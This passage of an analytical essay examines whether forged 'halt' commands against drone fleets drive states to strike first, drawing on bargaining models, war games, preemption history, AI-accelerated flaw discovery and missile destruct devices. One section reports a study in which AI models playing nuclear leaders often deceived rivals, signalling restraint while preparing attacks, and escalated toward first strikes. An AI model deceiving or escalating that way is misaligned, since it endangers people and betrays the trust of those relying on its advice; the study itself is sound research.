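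They apply the model to several events. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown software flaws, and somebody might have fixed any of them, so they infer that its persistence was low and that its makers were right to use it quickly. They think China acted too early in 2010, when it cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries then invested in mines elsewhere, and China lost a form of pressure it might have kept for years.

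These cases illustrate the model rather than test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimate the persistence and stakes from the same events they want to explain. A computer scientist writing for the University of Kent complained that using the model means guessing some probabilities and then measuring things that nobody can measure. That criticism is fair if a government wants to use the model to pick a date for its attack, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on exact numbers.

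The model needs one change to fit a forged halt. Forcing an adversary's armed fleet to land would probably start a war, so the stakes must be Red's gains minus the costs of war and the value of the peace it gives up. If Red prefers the existing bargain to war, the stakes are negative and Red should hold back, however fast its access is decaying. Decay gives Red a reason to act sooner only if it would already gain by fighting.

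### Different beliefs about who would win

Red might prefer to use its access as a threat to get what it wants without a war. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, explain why this is difficult. A vague threat sounds like a bluff, but describing the flaw in detail shows the victim what to repair. Nuclear weapons largely avoid this problem. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because knowing about them did little to help Americans stop them.

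Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that secret capabilities cannot deter, and that cyber operations are better for winning a war than for deterring one. The two sides may therefore enter a crisis with different beliefs about who would win. In the bargaining example, a Blue government that thought nobody could forge a halt would let Red have up to 60 per cent of the island rather than fight. Suppose Red can secretly halt Blue's drones at any time, with a 60 per cent chance of success. Red then has a 79 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first. After war costs of 15 per cent, that is worth 64 per cent of the island, so Red will reject Blue's best offer. If Blue knew the truth, it would expect only a 25 per cent chance of winning even if it struck first, worth 10 per cent of the island after the same costs. It would then concede up to 90 per cent, and many deals would be acceptable to both governments.

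The problem is worse when each side tries to frighten the other into backing down, because Blue doesn't know it has a reason to give way. Blue's allies may also act more boldly because they count on protection that no longer exists.

Gartzke and Lindsay consider a nuclear crisis and sort the outcomes by whether the attacker has actually gained access, whether the victim detects an intrusion, and whether the victim can repair it. The table restates their scheme in terms of Blue and Red.

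| | Red has access | Red has no access |
|---|---|---|
| Blue detects nothing | Greater risk of war | Deterrence holds |
| Blue detects an intrusion but can't repair it | Red coerces Blue, or Blue attacks while it still can | Red's bluff succeeds, or Blue attacks while it still can |
| Blue detects an intrusion and repairs it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

The right-hand column includes false alarms, in which Blue "detects" an intruder who isn't there. In the middle row, coercion is possible only briefly, until Blue finds a repair, and Blue may then break any promises it made. In the bottom row, Blue's weapons work again, but Blue has learned something alarming about Red's intentions.

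Most earlier writers worried about the middle row, where a frightened victim attacks. Gartzke and Lindsay think the undetected intrusion is more dangerous, because a victim who learns of its weakness may decide to compromise. They expect the greatest trouble between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state can break into the weak one's systems and may go unnoticed. The strong state wants this access in case deterrence fails, but having it makes that failure more likely.

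This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, with few cases behind it, and its proponents describe the added danger of nuclear war as a slight increase in a risk that is still tiny. A government can also allow for weaknesses it hasn't found. If Blue assumes that Red might be able to halt a third of Blue's drones, it will bargain more cautiously, and the gap between the two sides' beliefs will shrink.

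### What states choose to reveal

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long studied how states decide whether to do so in long peacetime rivalries, using American efforts to track Soviet submarines as their main case. They found that two factors matter most. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has, or could develop, another that does the same job, and if it expects the enemy to respond slowly or ineffectively.

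*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of the Korean airliner that the Soviet Union shot down in 1983. The Soviets lied about the circumstances, and the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to expose the lie. This revealed that the United States could intercept them, but that ability was useful rather than unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change in their procedures.

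At the other extreme was CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet command and control, described in documents that East German intelligence obtained. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, the plans included using computer-simulated voices to replace genuine orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines with false ones. This is the closest known Cold War plan to forging an order to halt, although it is unclear whether any of the false orders would have told crews to stop. Washington kept the programme secret, which made sense because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily.

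A forged halt is like CANOPY WING in that it may depend on a single flaw, which Blue can easily repair once it knows where to look. Red will therefore usually keep the capability secret, which leads to the mismatched beliefs that worry Gartzke and Lindsay.

Red might try to reveal what it can do without revealing how. Green and Long think the United States managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let Soviet intelligence learn that the technology worked while feeding it misleading details, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure. A software flaw is probably harder to protect this way. If Red landed one Blue drone as a demonstration, Blue would examine that drone's logs and could change every key in the fleet, even without knowing which one Red had stolen.

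A demonstration also leaves open whether Red would dare to go further. War on the Rocks raised this doubt about reported American intrusions into Russia's power grid, which showed that Washington could get in but not that it would risk cutting off power in a nuclear-armed country. Revealing access may still be worthwhile. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons to do so in a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of nerves, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Substituting for military action would suit Red if it would rather gain the island's fishing rights than fight a war.

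Secrecy inside a government can also keep its leaders from scrutinizing a capability before a crisis. Green and Long describe American war games, some of them classified, in which players may hear only that a secret capability exists and will work. One participant called this "magic pixie dust". If Red's cabinet has planned for years without knowing about the forged halt, its members may first hear of it during the crisis, from the officers who built it. The cabinet would then have little time to question the claimed chance of success.

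### Going on alert

A crisis raises the stakes and can also lower persistence. When Blue goes on alert, its engineers may change keys, install delayed updates, disconnect parts of the network and read logs that nobody has looked at for months. Any of these steps could close Red's way in, even if the engineers don't suspect Red of anything in particular.

In the earlier case, Red had 95 per cent persistence and stakes of 4, and did better by waiting. Suppose Red now learns that Blue will go on alert tomorrow, and that any access that survives the alert will be as durable as before. Keeping the access is worth 5.00 multiplied by its chance of surviving. If that chance is below 80 per cent, Red does better by acting tonight. An alert that Blue intends as a precaution can therefore lead Red to attack sooner.

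Japan faced a similar choice before Pearl Harbor. Gartzke and Lindsay note that if Japan had warned the United States of what it could do, the Americans could have dispersed their fleet and spoiled the attack. They also argue that an attack like the one CANOPY WING was meant to support could happen only once, because the Soviet Union would have changed the arrangements the Americans had studied while restoring its communications.

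*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, considers what happens if the victim finds an intruder during a crisis. It takes a crisis between the United States and China as the case in which cyber capabilities are most likely to create new risks of escalation. Discovery would be especially awkward in the island case because Blue would want to fix the vulnerability at once, but Red might be watching and could treat the repair as its last chance to attack.

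However, an alert doesn't always favour an early attack. Drones in a hangar with their radios off can't receive a forged order, though Red can bomb the hangar instead. If Blue's alert puts 1,000 drones in the air over the sea, a halt could destroy most of them. Red might prefer to wait for Blue to mobilise if Red's access is likely to survive. The pressure to act early is greatest when Blue responds to an alert by changing its keys before launching its drones.

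### Why doubt can cause restraint

Many scholars think perishable, unreliable access makes leaders more careful. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in Strategic Studies Quarterly in 2019 that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation. A leader who wants to hit back at once may find that nobody has prepared a way into the right target. Even with access, an attack's effects may be small or hard to predict, and the state may lose a valuable source of intelligence by carrying it out. A commander may well choose a missile over untested software.

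According to Schneider, researchers who start from theories of nuclear stability mostly expect cyber operations to increase the danger, while those who study past cyber operations, surveys and war games find little escalation and sometimes find that cyber operations calm a crisis. Schneider thinks an attacker's uncertainty reduces deliberate escalation but makes inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely.

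In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) supports the case for caution on technical grounds. Lindsay thinks most nuclear states have some ability to attack a rival's command networks, but stresses that remote access to those networks is hard to gain.

The record of restraint is encouraging, but it comes mostly from ordinary rivalry. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses notes that scholars of interstate rivalry have long recognised that a dispute is not necessarily a crisis. A government that ignores an intrusion into its email in a quiet year may react differently if it finds one in its weapons while an enemy fleet is at sea. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that in calmer times states may use cyber operations to release pressure, because the operations are temporary and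 kill nobody. In an acute crisis, when war seems likely anyway, leaders are tempted to use the same capabilities early because they work best by surprise.

The disagreement is partly about two kinds of doubt that have opposite effects. If Red doubts that its access works, it has less reason to attack. In the bargaining example, a forged halt ruled out every deal once its chance of working reached 25 per cent, so if a cabinet cut its estimate from 40 to 20 per cent, peace could hold again. If Red trusts its access today but doubts that it will last until next week, attacking now is as attractive as before and waiting is less attractive.

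Borghard and Lonergan's argument is strongest on the first kind of doubt, which is probably the larger one for an attack on a whole fleet. An attacker that can't test its method should assume a much lower chance of complete success than its engineers claim. But leaders don't always make that correction, and in a crisis the engineers may be the only people who understand the method.

### AI and the supply of software flaws

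In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev could assume that an unused software flaw would often last a long time. They cited evidence that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws in two popular web browsers over three years. They also predicted that more searching would shorten the life of a flaw, because somebody else would be more likely to find and report it, and that attackers would then use their flaws sooner.

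AI has made that search much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, its update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Several partners were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

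Repair has sped up too, but unevenly. By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software and reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers. It knew of released fixes for 629, or about 12 per cent of those reported, and many users may not have installed them. Checking and repairing flaws takes human effort, and Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies working on their own code moved faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another of Anthropic's models.

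A military that owns its drone software is more like those companies. Blue can give an AI model its complete source code, while Red may have to work from a few captured drones. But Blue has to test each change before trusting it on an armed weapon, and it may be unable to update drones already at sea. Many systems also share open-source components, so a flaw in one can become public before Blue has replaced that component. Finding flaws faster also does little to stop Red from using a stolen key or bribing an officer.

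Faster repair makes Red likely to lose any particular route into Blue's systems sooner, which by itself would push Red to strike earlier. But Red can use AI to find replacements, and before a war it only needs some route to be open when it decides to strike. Suppose AI-assisted repair cuts the chance that a given route survives the month from 95 to 50 per cent, but Red has a 90 per cent chance of replacing a lost route within that month. Its chance of having access next month is then 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.90, or 95 per cent. Red can be as patient as before, but it has to keep searching.

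Red has the most reason to hurry when it has access today but doesn't expect to find another way in after losing it. This could happen if Blue announced that it would install thoroughly checked software across its fleet in March. Red would know roughly when its access would end, and if it already had something to gain from war, it would have a reason to attack in February. After March the danger would be lower than ever, because Red would have no access to lose.

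Evidence from 2026 suggests that much widely used software has not yet had such a repair, and that people are finding flaws faster than they can fix them. Nobody has published comparable figures for military drones. Blue's own search for flaws could also alarm its ministers. If it found 300 serious flaws, the engineers could fix them all but might not know whether Red had already used one to get in.

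## Do leaders strike first because they can disable or be disabled?

Blue's ministers could repair those 300 flaws and wait, or attack while their drones still fly. Under Premise 3, a government in this position may well attack. The evidence suggests that being able to disable an enemy affects leaders quite differently from fearing that an enemy can disable them.

### Wars that began from fear

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars among 67 wars between states since 1816. He counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker's main motive was fear of an imminent attack, which ruled out preventive wars and wars to seize land. Only three wars qualified, which the Carnegie Council lists as World War I, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. Reiter found other important motives in all three.

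The 1967 war most resembles the island case, because both sides' aircraft were easy to destroy on the ground. Israel's air force struck first and wrecked most of Egypt's within hours. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff wanted to bomb first, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because Israel would need American help and might not get that help if it looked like the aggressor. Reiter thinks political consequences like this help explain why preemption is so rare.

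Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, gets a much higher figure by asking a broader question. Of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997, Lindley classes 19 to 33 per cent as preemptive or preventive, with 29 per cent as the best estimate. These are wars in which a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. The databases don't record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so Lindley can't separate preemptive wars from preventive ones.

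The two counts are compatible. Lindley's best estimate is about 23 wars, and if Reiter is right that three were preemptive, about 20 were preventive. Leaders seem more willing to go to war over a shift in power they expect in the next few years than over an attack they expect this week. If so, Blue is more likely to start a war after learning that Red will be able to ground Blue's fleet next year than after finding odd log entries tonight.

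Lindley also found that the states that started these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, whereas states that attacked to change the status quo were at least twice as strong as their victims. Weak states may strike first because waiting looks hopeless. *Striking First*, a RAND study of American policy by Mueller, Castillo and colleagues (2006), similarly argues that a state that is sure the United States will attack may see going first as its only way to make up for its weakness, and that threats of retaliation won't restrain leaders who expect to lose power anyway.

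North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for automatic retaliation. According to Schneider, it also threatens preemptive nuclear war if leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "on the horizon". But a government that wants to deter its enemies has good reason to appear ready to strike first, so the law is better evidence of what North Korea wants others to believe than of what it would do.

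### Attacks that take seconds

The wars in Reiter's study all began with troops crossing a border or aircraft dropping bombs. A forged stop command takes seconds to send and may kill nobody, which could reduce the political damage from striking first. If Meir had been able to switch off Egypt's tanks for a day, with no proof of who had done it, she might have found it easier to strike first.

But Israel would still have had to use that day for something. If Red grounds Blue's drones and then bombs them, everyone will know who started the war, and Red will again face most of the political damage of striking first. Otherwise, Blue may have its fleet back within hours, and Red may be unable to get in the same way again.

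The speed of a forged halt also changes the warning a frightened government gets. Leaders who preempt need some sign that an attack is coming, which in the past was usually the movement of troops, ships or aircraft. Red can send a forged halt without moving anything, so Blue's ministers might never come to think an attack is imminent, or they might feel uneasy all the time. Blue would still have some warning signs, because the landing force and the bombers that make the halt worthwhile have to move. Mueller and colleagues stress that such signs are hard to read, since even conspicuous preparations can be a feint or a defensive measure.

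Counting wars can also mislead. Three in 67 wars began through preemption, but Blue's ministers need to know how often a crisis leads to such a war. One of Lindley's databases contains about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. Three preemptive wars in 2,300 disputes is about one in 770. That rate is less reassuring than it looks, because in many of those disputes neither side had much to gain by going first, and none involved a large fleet that an enemy could ground with a message. Even a rare route to war can matter a great deal, since World War I, one of the three, killed millions of people.

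Reiter's count is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the danger. It is weaker evidence of what leaders would do if striking first did them much less political harm.

### A war game with 115 teams

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a war game to separate the effect of having a cyber weapon from the effect of fearing one. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 people played in 115 teams. They played at places including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, Harvard and Stanford, and at gatherings of mostly naval officers in Norway and Argentina. The players ranged from students to a former head of state. About 71 per cent were American, and 56 per cent had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 16 per cent were experts in nuclear issues and 15 per cent in cyber.

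Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal forces, including nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Each team wrote a plan and chose from 16 possible actions. All 115 teams played the first scenario and 97 played the second.

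The researchers randomly assigned each team an *exploit*, a *vulnerability*, both, or neither. A team with an exploit could attack Other State's nuclear command and control, and a team with a vulnerability learned that Other State could do the same to it. The handouts described the attack in nearly the same words in both cases. It would probably work, stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time, and be fairly covert. Teams with an exploit also read that it was unclear how long their access would last, while those with a vulnerability read that it was unclear how to fix it.

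The researchers acknowledge that such a strong capability is unlikely in practice. They chose it because if it made no difference to the players, a weaker one probably wouldn't either.

| | Exploit and vulnerability | Exploit only | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams in the first scenario | 30 | 27 | 30 | 28 |
| Put nuclear forces on alert | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| Used their exploit | about 22% | 45% | – | – |
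| Teams in the second scenario | 26 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Used their exploit | 92% | 82% | – | – |
| Launched a nuclear attack | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, about eight did, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams with one would be about 1 in 270, so this is probably not luck. The evidence for the other differences in nuclear behaviour is weaker. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is about five teams against three, and the differences in nuclear alert in the first scenario could easily be due to chance.

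Having only a vulnerability seems to have made teams more careful. These teams were the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second scenario. In surveys, 60 per cent of their players said after the first scenario that the vulnerability had restrained their use of nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so after the second. One player explained that the team "didn't think we'd be able to" use nuclear weapons. No team cited fear of a cyber vulnerability in its written plan as a reason for a nuclear attack.

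The exploit, by contrast, was so popular that just over 30 per cent of the teams without one included it in their second-scenario plans, even though nothing in their briefing suggested that they had one. Many players who used the exploit called it less escalatory than their other options, but their most common reason for using it was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack.

In the second scenario, 43 teams described a campaign to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use only the cyber exploit, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four left it out. Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence. The handouts presented exploits and vulnerabilities as equally uncertain, but players tended to trust their own exploit and play down their own vulnerability. Some planned to patch the vulnerability even though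 they had no way to find it.

### When both sides can disable each other

The teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability most closely resemble Blue and Red in the island case. According to the bargaining model, they should have been the most eager to go first. But in the first scenario they used their exploit only about half as often as teams with an exploit but no vulnerability, and 23 per cent of their players said the vulnerability had restrained their use of cyber operations. This looks like deterrence, although the numbers are small.

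That restraint disappeared in the second scenario, and some teams now cited the vulnerability as their reason for using the exploit. One wrote that it had to assume Other State had compromised its nuclear command system, so it would attack Other State's system to gain time. Fear led to disabling attacks, but mainly after the war had begun and among teams that could disable the enemy.

Other vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or automated the launch. One team ordered those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Other State successfully attacked the command network, even if the attack was not nuclear. Such orders make a deliberate first strike less attractive to the enemy but make it easier for a technical failure to start a nuclear war.

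The game is the best evidence on premise 3, though it is an imperfect match for a forged halt. Most players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. One player who wanted to use them reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state. There is no such taboo against attacking an airfield with conventional drones, so a frightened cabinet might do it more readily. The article compares the four groups on nuclear attack, nuclear alert and cyber attacks on nuclear command. Blue would be considering a conventional attack, and the article doesn't show whether the vulnerable teams were quicker to launch one.

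Each team also made only one move per scenario and had no live opponent who could see it go on alert, become alarmed and respond. The game therefore could not have produced Schelling's multiplier, which depends on two governments reacting to each other. A better test would have two live teams play several rounds, each with an automated conventional fleet that the other might be able to halt. No public war game appears to have done this.

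### Why cyber operations rarely escalate

Schneider reviews several kinds of studies that found restraint. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected cyber incidents between rival states and found that they rarely led to anything more violent. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016, and found that the cyberattacks had little measurable effect on the fighting. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found little escalation in war games. Sarah Kreps and Schneider asked Americans about attacks that did similar damage by different means, and respondents were less willing to escalate over a cyberattack.

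Whether these findings apply to a forged halt depends on why the victims held back. Schneider reports Erik Gartzke's argument that most cyber operations do too little physical harm to play more than a minor role, and Jon Lindsay points to the short-lived effects of Stuxnet. If they are right, states held back largely because the attacks were weak. A forged halt that grounded 1,000 drones during a crisis would be a stronger attack, so past restraint would be a poor guide to how the victim would respond.

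Kreps and Schneider offer a more encouraging explanation, suggesting that cyberattacks don't arouse the same emotions as more visible uses of force, so people might stay fairly calm even after a damaging one. Their survey supports this because it compares attacks with similar effects. But the respondents were members of the public answering questions at home, under no immediate military threat.

Another explanation is that rivals hold back because their civilian and military networks depend on each other. That dependence may protect a shared communications network, but it does little to protect a halt channel that carries only stop orders for one side's drones.

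### Could a bloodless halt calm a crisis?

Suppose Blue's drones are closing on Red's ships. Red could shoot them down, hope they turn back, or make them land. If they land safely, nobody dies, Blue can recover them, and both governments have time to talk. In the nearest real example, President Trump cancelled air strikes on Iran in June 2019 while a cyber operation went ahead. Players in the war game who called their exploit less escalatory reasoned similarly.

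Blue might see the halt very differently, because for the first few minutes one meant to calm the crisis looks exactly like one meant to open a war. Blue's commanders would have to decide whether to use their crewed ships and aircraft before any bombs from Red arrived. They couldn't safely assume Red meant well, especially since the war-game teams so often planned to follow their exploit with other attacks.

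Red could make its intentions clearer by stopping only the drones nearest its ships, announcing this at once and keeping its bombers on the ground. This might work, but it would reveal Red's access to Blue's drones while leaving most of them in the air. A government that expected war would probably save that access for something larger. A halt meant to calm the crisis is therefore most plausible when Red wants to avoid war and believes that Blue does too, though Red might then be able to calm the crisis with a telephone call instead.

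No nuclear-armed power is publicly known to have disabled a comparable rival's forces during a crisis. The events of June 2019 show that a cyber operation can accompany a decision not to bomb a weaker, non-nuclear state, but they don't show how Washington, Moscow or Beijing would react if its own weapons stopped responding to commands. No real case supports the opposite prediction either, that a bloodless halt would start a war between such powers.

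### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human players with AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in games against the other two and against a copy of itself. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. One superpower had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader more willing to take risks.

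In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing its rival's choices. The two didn't have to match, so a model could signal restraint while preparing to attack. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and disclosed the accident only to that model.

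The models often used deception, and threats more often led the rival to escalate than to comply. No model ever accommodated its rival or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks occurred but were rare. Payne also reports that one model was willing to launch a first strike when it perceived vulnerability.

One of the seven scenarios was about fear of a first strike. If the 21 games were spread evenly, each scenario had only three, with different models playing. That is too few to tell whether this fear made the models more aggressive than, for example, a dispute over resources did.

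The effect of time limits is easier to see. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at the deadline. Perishable access also gives a state a kind of deadline, so it may encourage escalation in a similar way. But each of these win rates is based on four to eight games.

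The simulation shows how three models behaved, but it is a poor guide to what a cabinet would do. The models were trained on a vast amount of text that probably included Schelling and other nuclear strategists, so they may have been reproducing arguments about crises instead of responding as a frightened minister would, and they had no cities to lose. The teams in Schneider and colleagues' game mostly wanted to restore the status quo and avoid nuclear war, though that game's rules differed from the simulation's. Payne cites a closer comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. That difference would matter in the island case if Blue's ministers asked such a model whether to attack.

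### How strong is each link?

In the table, "moderate" means an experiment supports the link but no real crisis has tested it properly. "Weak" means the evidence is indirect, mixed or based on very few cases.

| Link | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A government that can disable its enemy does so before a war | 45% of exploit-only teams in the first scenario | Weak to moderate |
| A government that can disable its enemy does so once a war has begun | 82–92% of teams with an exploit in the second scenario | Moderate |
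| The ability to disable an enemy encourages other attacks | Most plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces relied on the exploit, and only exploit teams used nuclear weapons | Moderate |
| Fear of being disabled is enough to cause an attack | Three preemptive wars in 67, and restraint among teams with only a vulnerability | Weak |
| Fear leads a government that can disable its enemy to do so first | Restraint in the first scenario, but not in the second | Weak |
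| A bloodless halt calms a crisis | Surveys and the events of June 2019 | Weak |

The wars of 2026 don't raise the third grade, because the attackers appear to have had other reasons for fighting. The fourth grade is weak partly because the war game measured fear by the use of nuclear weapons, so it may understate how readily a frightened government would use conventional ones.

Premise 3 therefore holds better for governments that trust their own ability to disable an enemy than for governments that fear being disabled. Blue should worry most about a Red government whose engineers have told it that the forged halt will work. Making Red doubt that the halt will work would probably do more to prevent war than reassuring Red that its own drones are safe.

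## Why states refuse or remove stop mechanisms

Blue could make Red's forged halt orders useless by building its weapons without a channel for receiving halt orders. The United States made that choice for its nuclear missiles during the Cold War and is not known to have changed it.

The United States does put a stop mechanism on its Minuteman III missiles when it tests them, because a test missile might veer off course. Technicians attach an explosive charge to each stage, as von Hippel explains in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (2024). If a safety officer sends the destruct command, the charges split the stages open and the missile falls into the sea. An officer used such charges to destroy the space shuttle's boosters after the *Challenger* explosion in 1986, and Energy Daily has described a Minuteman III test that ended in mid-air after an "anomaly".

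Missiles with nuclear warheads carry no such device. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* on the reason. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, feared that the Soviets "might find a way to detonate them all in midflight". Losing one missile out of a thousand would hardly have mattered, but SAC was worried about a common-mode failure, in which the same weakness would let the Soviets destroy every missile.

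Allen and Levin also quote General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, who warned that a safety device could let people with the right knowledge "dud" the weapon. They take him to be discussing recall. He may have meant locks on the launcher, but the objection is much the same.

An incident on 10 January 1984 gives some idea of what it is like to have no stop mechanism. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* recounts that, because of a computer fault, a Minuteman crew received a signal that their missile, with three warheads aimed at Russia, was starting to launch itself. Security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later said there had been no real risk, but parking the truck was a written procedure, so someone had thought the risk large enough to plan for.

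Von Hippel writes that the United States has "not a single system" for dealing with a mistaken or unauthorized launch. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, replies that any centre that can launch a missile can also send it an "inhibit launch" order, and that crews have manual locks and safing pins. Air Force rules for nuclear software also make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. Costlow is right about missiles in their silos, but none of these measures works after launch. The Air Force evidently doesn't object to every kind of stop order. It may accept this one because a crew has some chance of noticing and correcting a false order while the missile is still on the ground.

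### Frankel's proposal

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the most detailed public answer to SAC's fear. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) proposed a "destructive action link", a *post-launch destruct* device that would let a state destroy its own missile in flight.

Frankel thought the United States had already partly committed itself to building a stop mechanism. Under the Accidents Agreement of 1971, if an accident or unauthorized act threatens to cause a nuclear explosion, the country that owns the weapon must "immediately make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it. A government could answer that this covers only what its existing equipment allows, but that would make it an odd promise for a missile that nobody can stop.

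Under this system, satellites and radars would detect the launch and report it to a control centre. Somebody with the authority to order a launch would decide whether this one was genuine. If it wasn't, the centre would send a destruct code to the missile through a satellite, and Washington would tell Moscow what was happening. Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter on the satellite would be enough, so most of the cost would come from launching satellites and modifying warheads.

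Quietly disarming the warhead would be the cheapest method, but Moscow would still see a missile coming and might retaliate before it landed. Frankel wanted the Soviets to know the missile's position and path so that they could watch its destruction. He also considered setting off the warhead in space at very low power, because the X-rays would prove that it was gone. Cruise missiles would be easier, since a stop order could turn them out to sea and make them climb to where radar could detect them. Blue's drones are more like cruise missiles in this respect, but Blue would still need to convince Red that they had been stopped.

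Frankel then addressed the fear that an enemy would use the device. Each missile would hold its own random number and destroy itself only on receiving that number. A spy who intercepted one code would learn nothing about the others. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the receiver would accept only a few attempts. Even 100 attempts would give an enemy only about one chance in 43 million of destroying a given missile. An enemy who made 100 attempts against each of 1,000 missiles would have about one chance in 43,000 of destroying any of them.

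The main danger was therefore that an enemy would steal the codes, not guess them. Frankel suggested storing them in several protected places, each with the codes for only part of the arsenal. The military could also split each code, so that a thief would need pieces from two or more places. Frankel admitted that some risk would remain, especially higher in the chain of command, where more codes would be in one place.

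To deal with that risk, he proposed keeping the destruct device live in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to fire, they could send a separate "disable code" to turn it off permanently. An enemy who stole the disable codes could use them only to turn off the safety device, not to disable America's missiles.

Under this arrangement, Frankel would keep the destruct device live on missiles launched on warning of an attack, because the warning might be false. If the attack were real, the Soviets could still have destroyed those missiles with stolen codes. SAC would have minded this weakness most, because the Soviets would have had the most to gain from stolen codes in a surprise attack.

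McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told Frankel in 1989 that "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Nobody can honestly say that about a halt channel, but a missile without one also carries a risk, because a crew might launch it by mistake and be unable to stop it. A president who demands certainty only about the channel's risk will always refuse it, however good the codes are.

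Frankel searched archives and asked former officials but found no government study of the idea. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes one that soon followed, which Defense Secretary Dick Cheney commissioned from a committee led by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. The committee examined post-launch destruct devices for missiles of every range, and eventually for bombs, and a study group developed five options. The committee also considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea.

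The government fitted the locks to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. The committee's recommendations on destruct devices are not public. Von Hippel wrote in 2024 that nuclear-armed Minuteman missiles still had no destruct devices, because the code might leak.

Allen and Levin want the Pentagon to reconsider destruct devices as it develops the Sentinel, the Minuteman's replacement. They argue that two generations of officials have underestimated how well engineers can protect a missile's electronics. Controllers could load new codes just before launch and reach the missile by radio for most of its half-hour flight. They are probably right about the codes, which were already very hard to guess in 1990. But American strategic missiles are now completely isolated in flight. A destruct device would add a receiver, software, satellites and people with access to the codes, and a flaw in any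 of these might give an enemy access. SAC's old worry is more reasonable than Frankel's arithmetic suggests, given the number of flaws that AI models found in widely used software in 2026.

### Locks before launch

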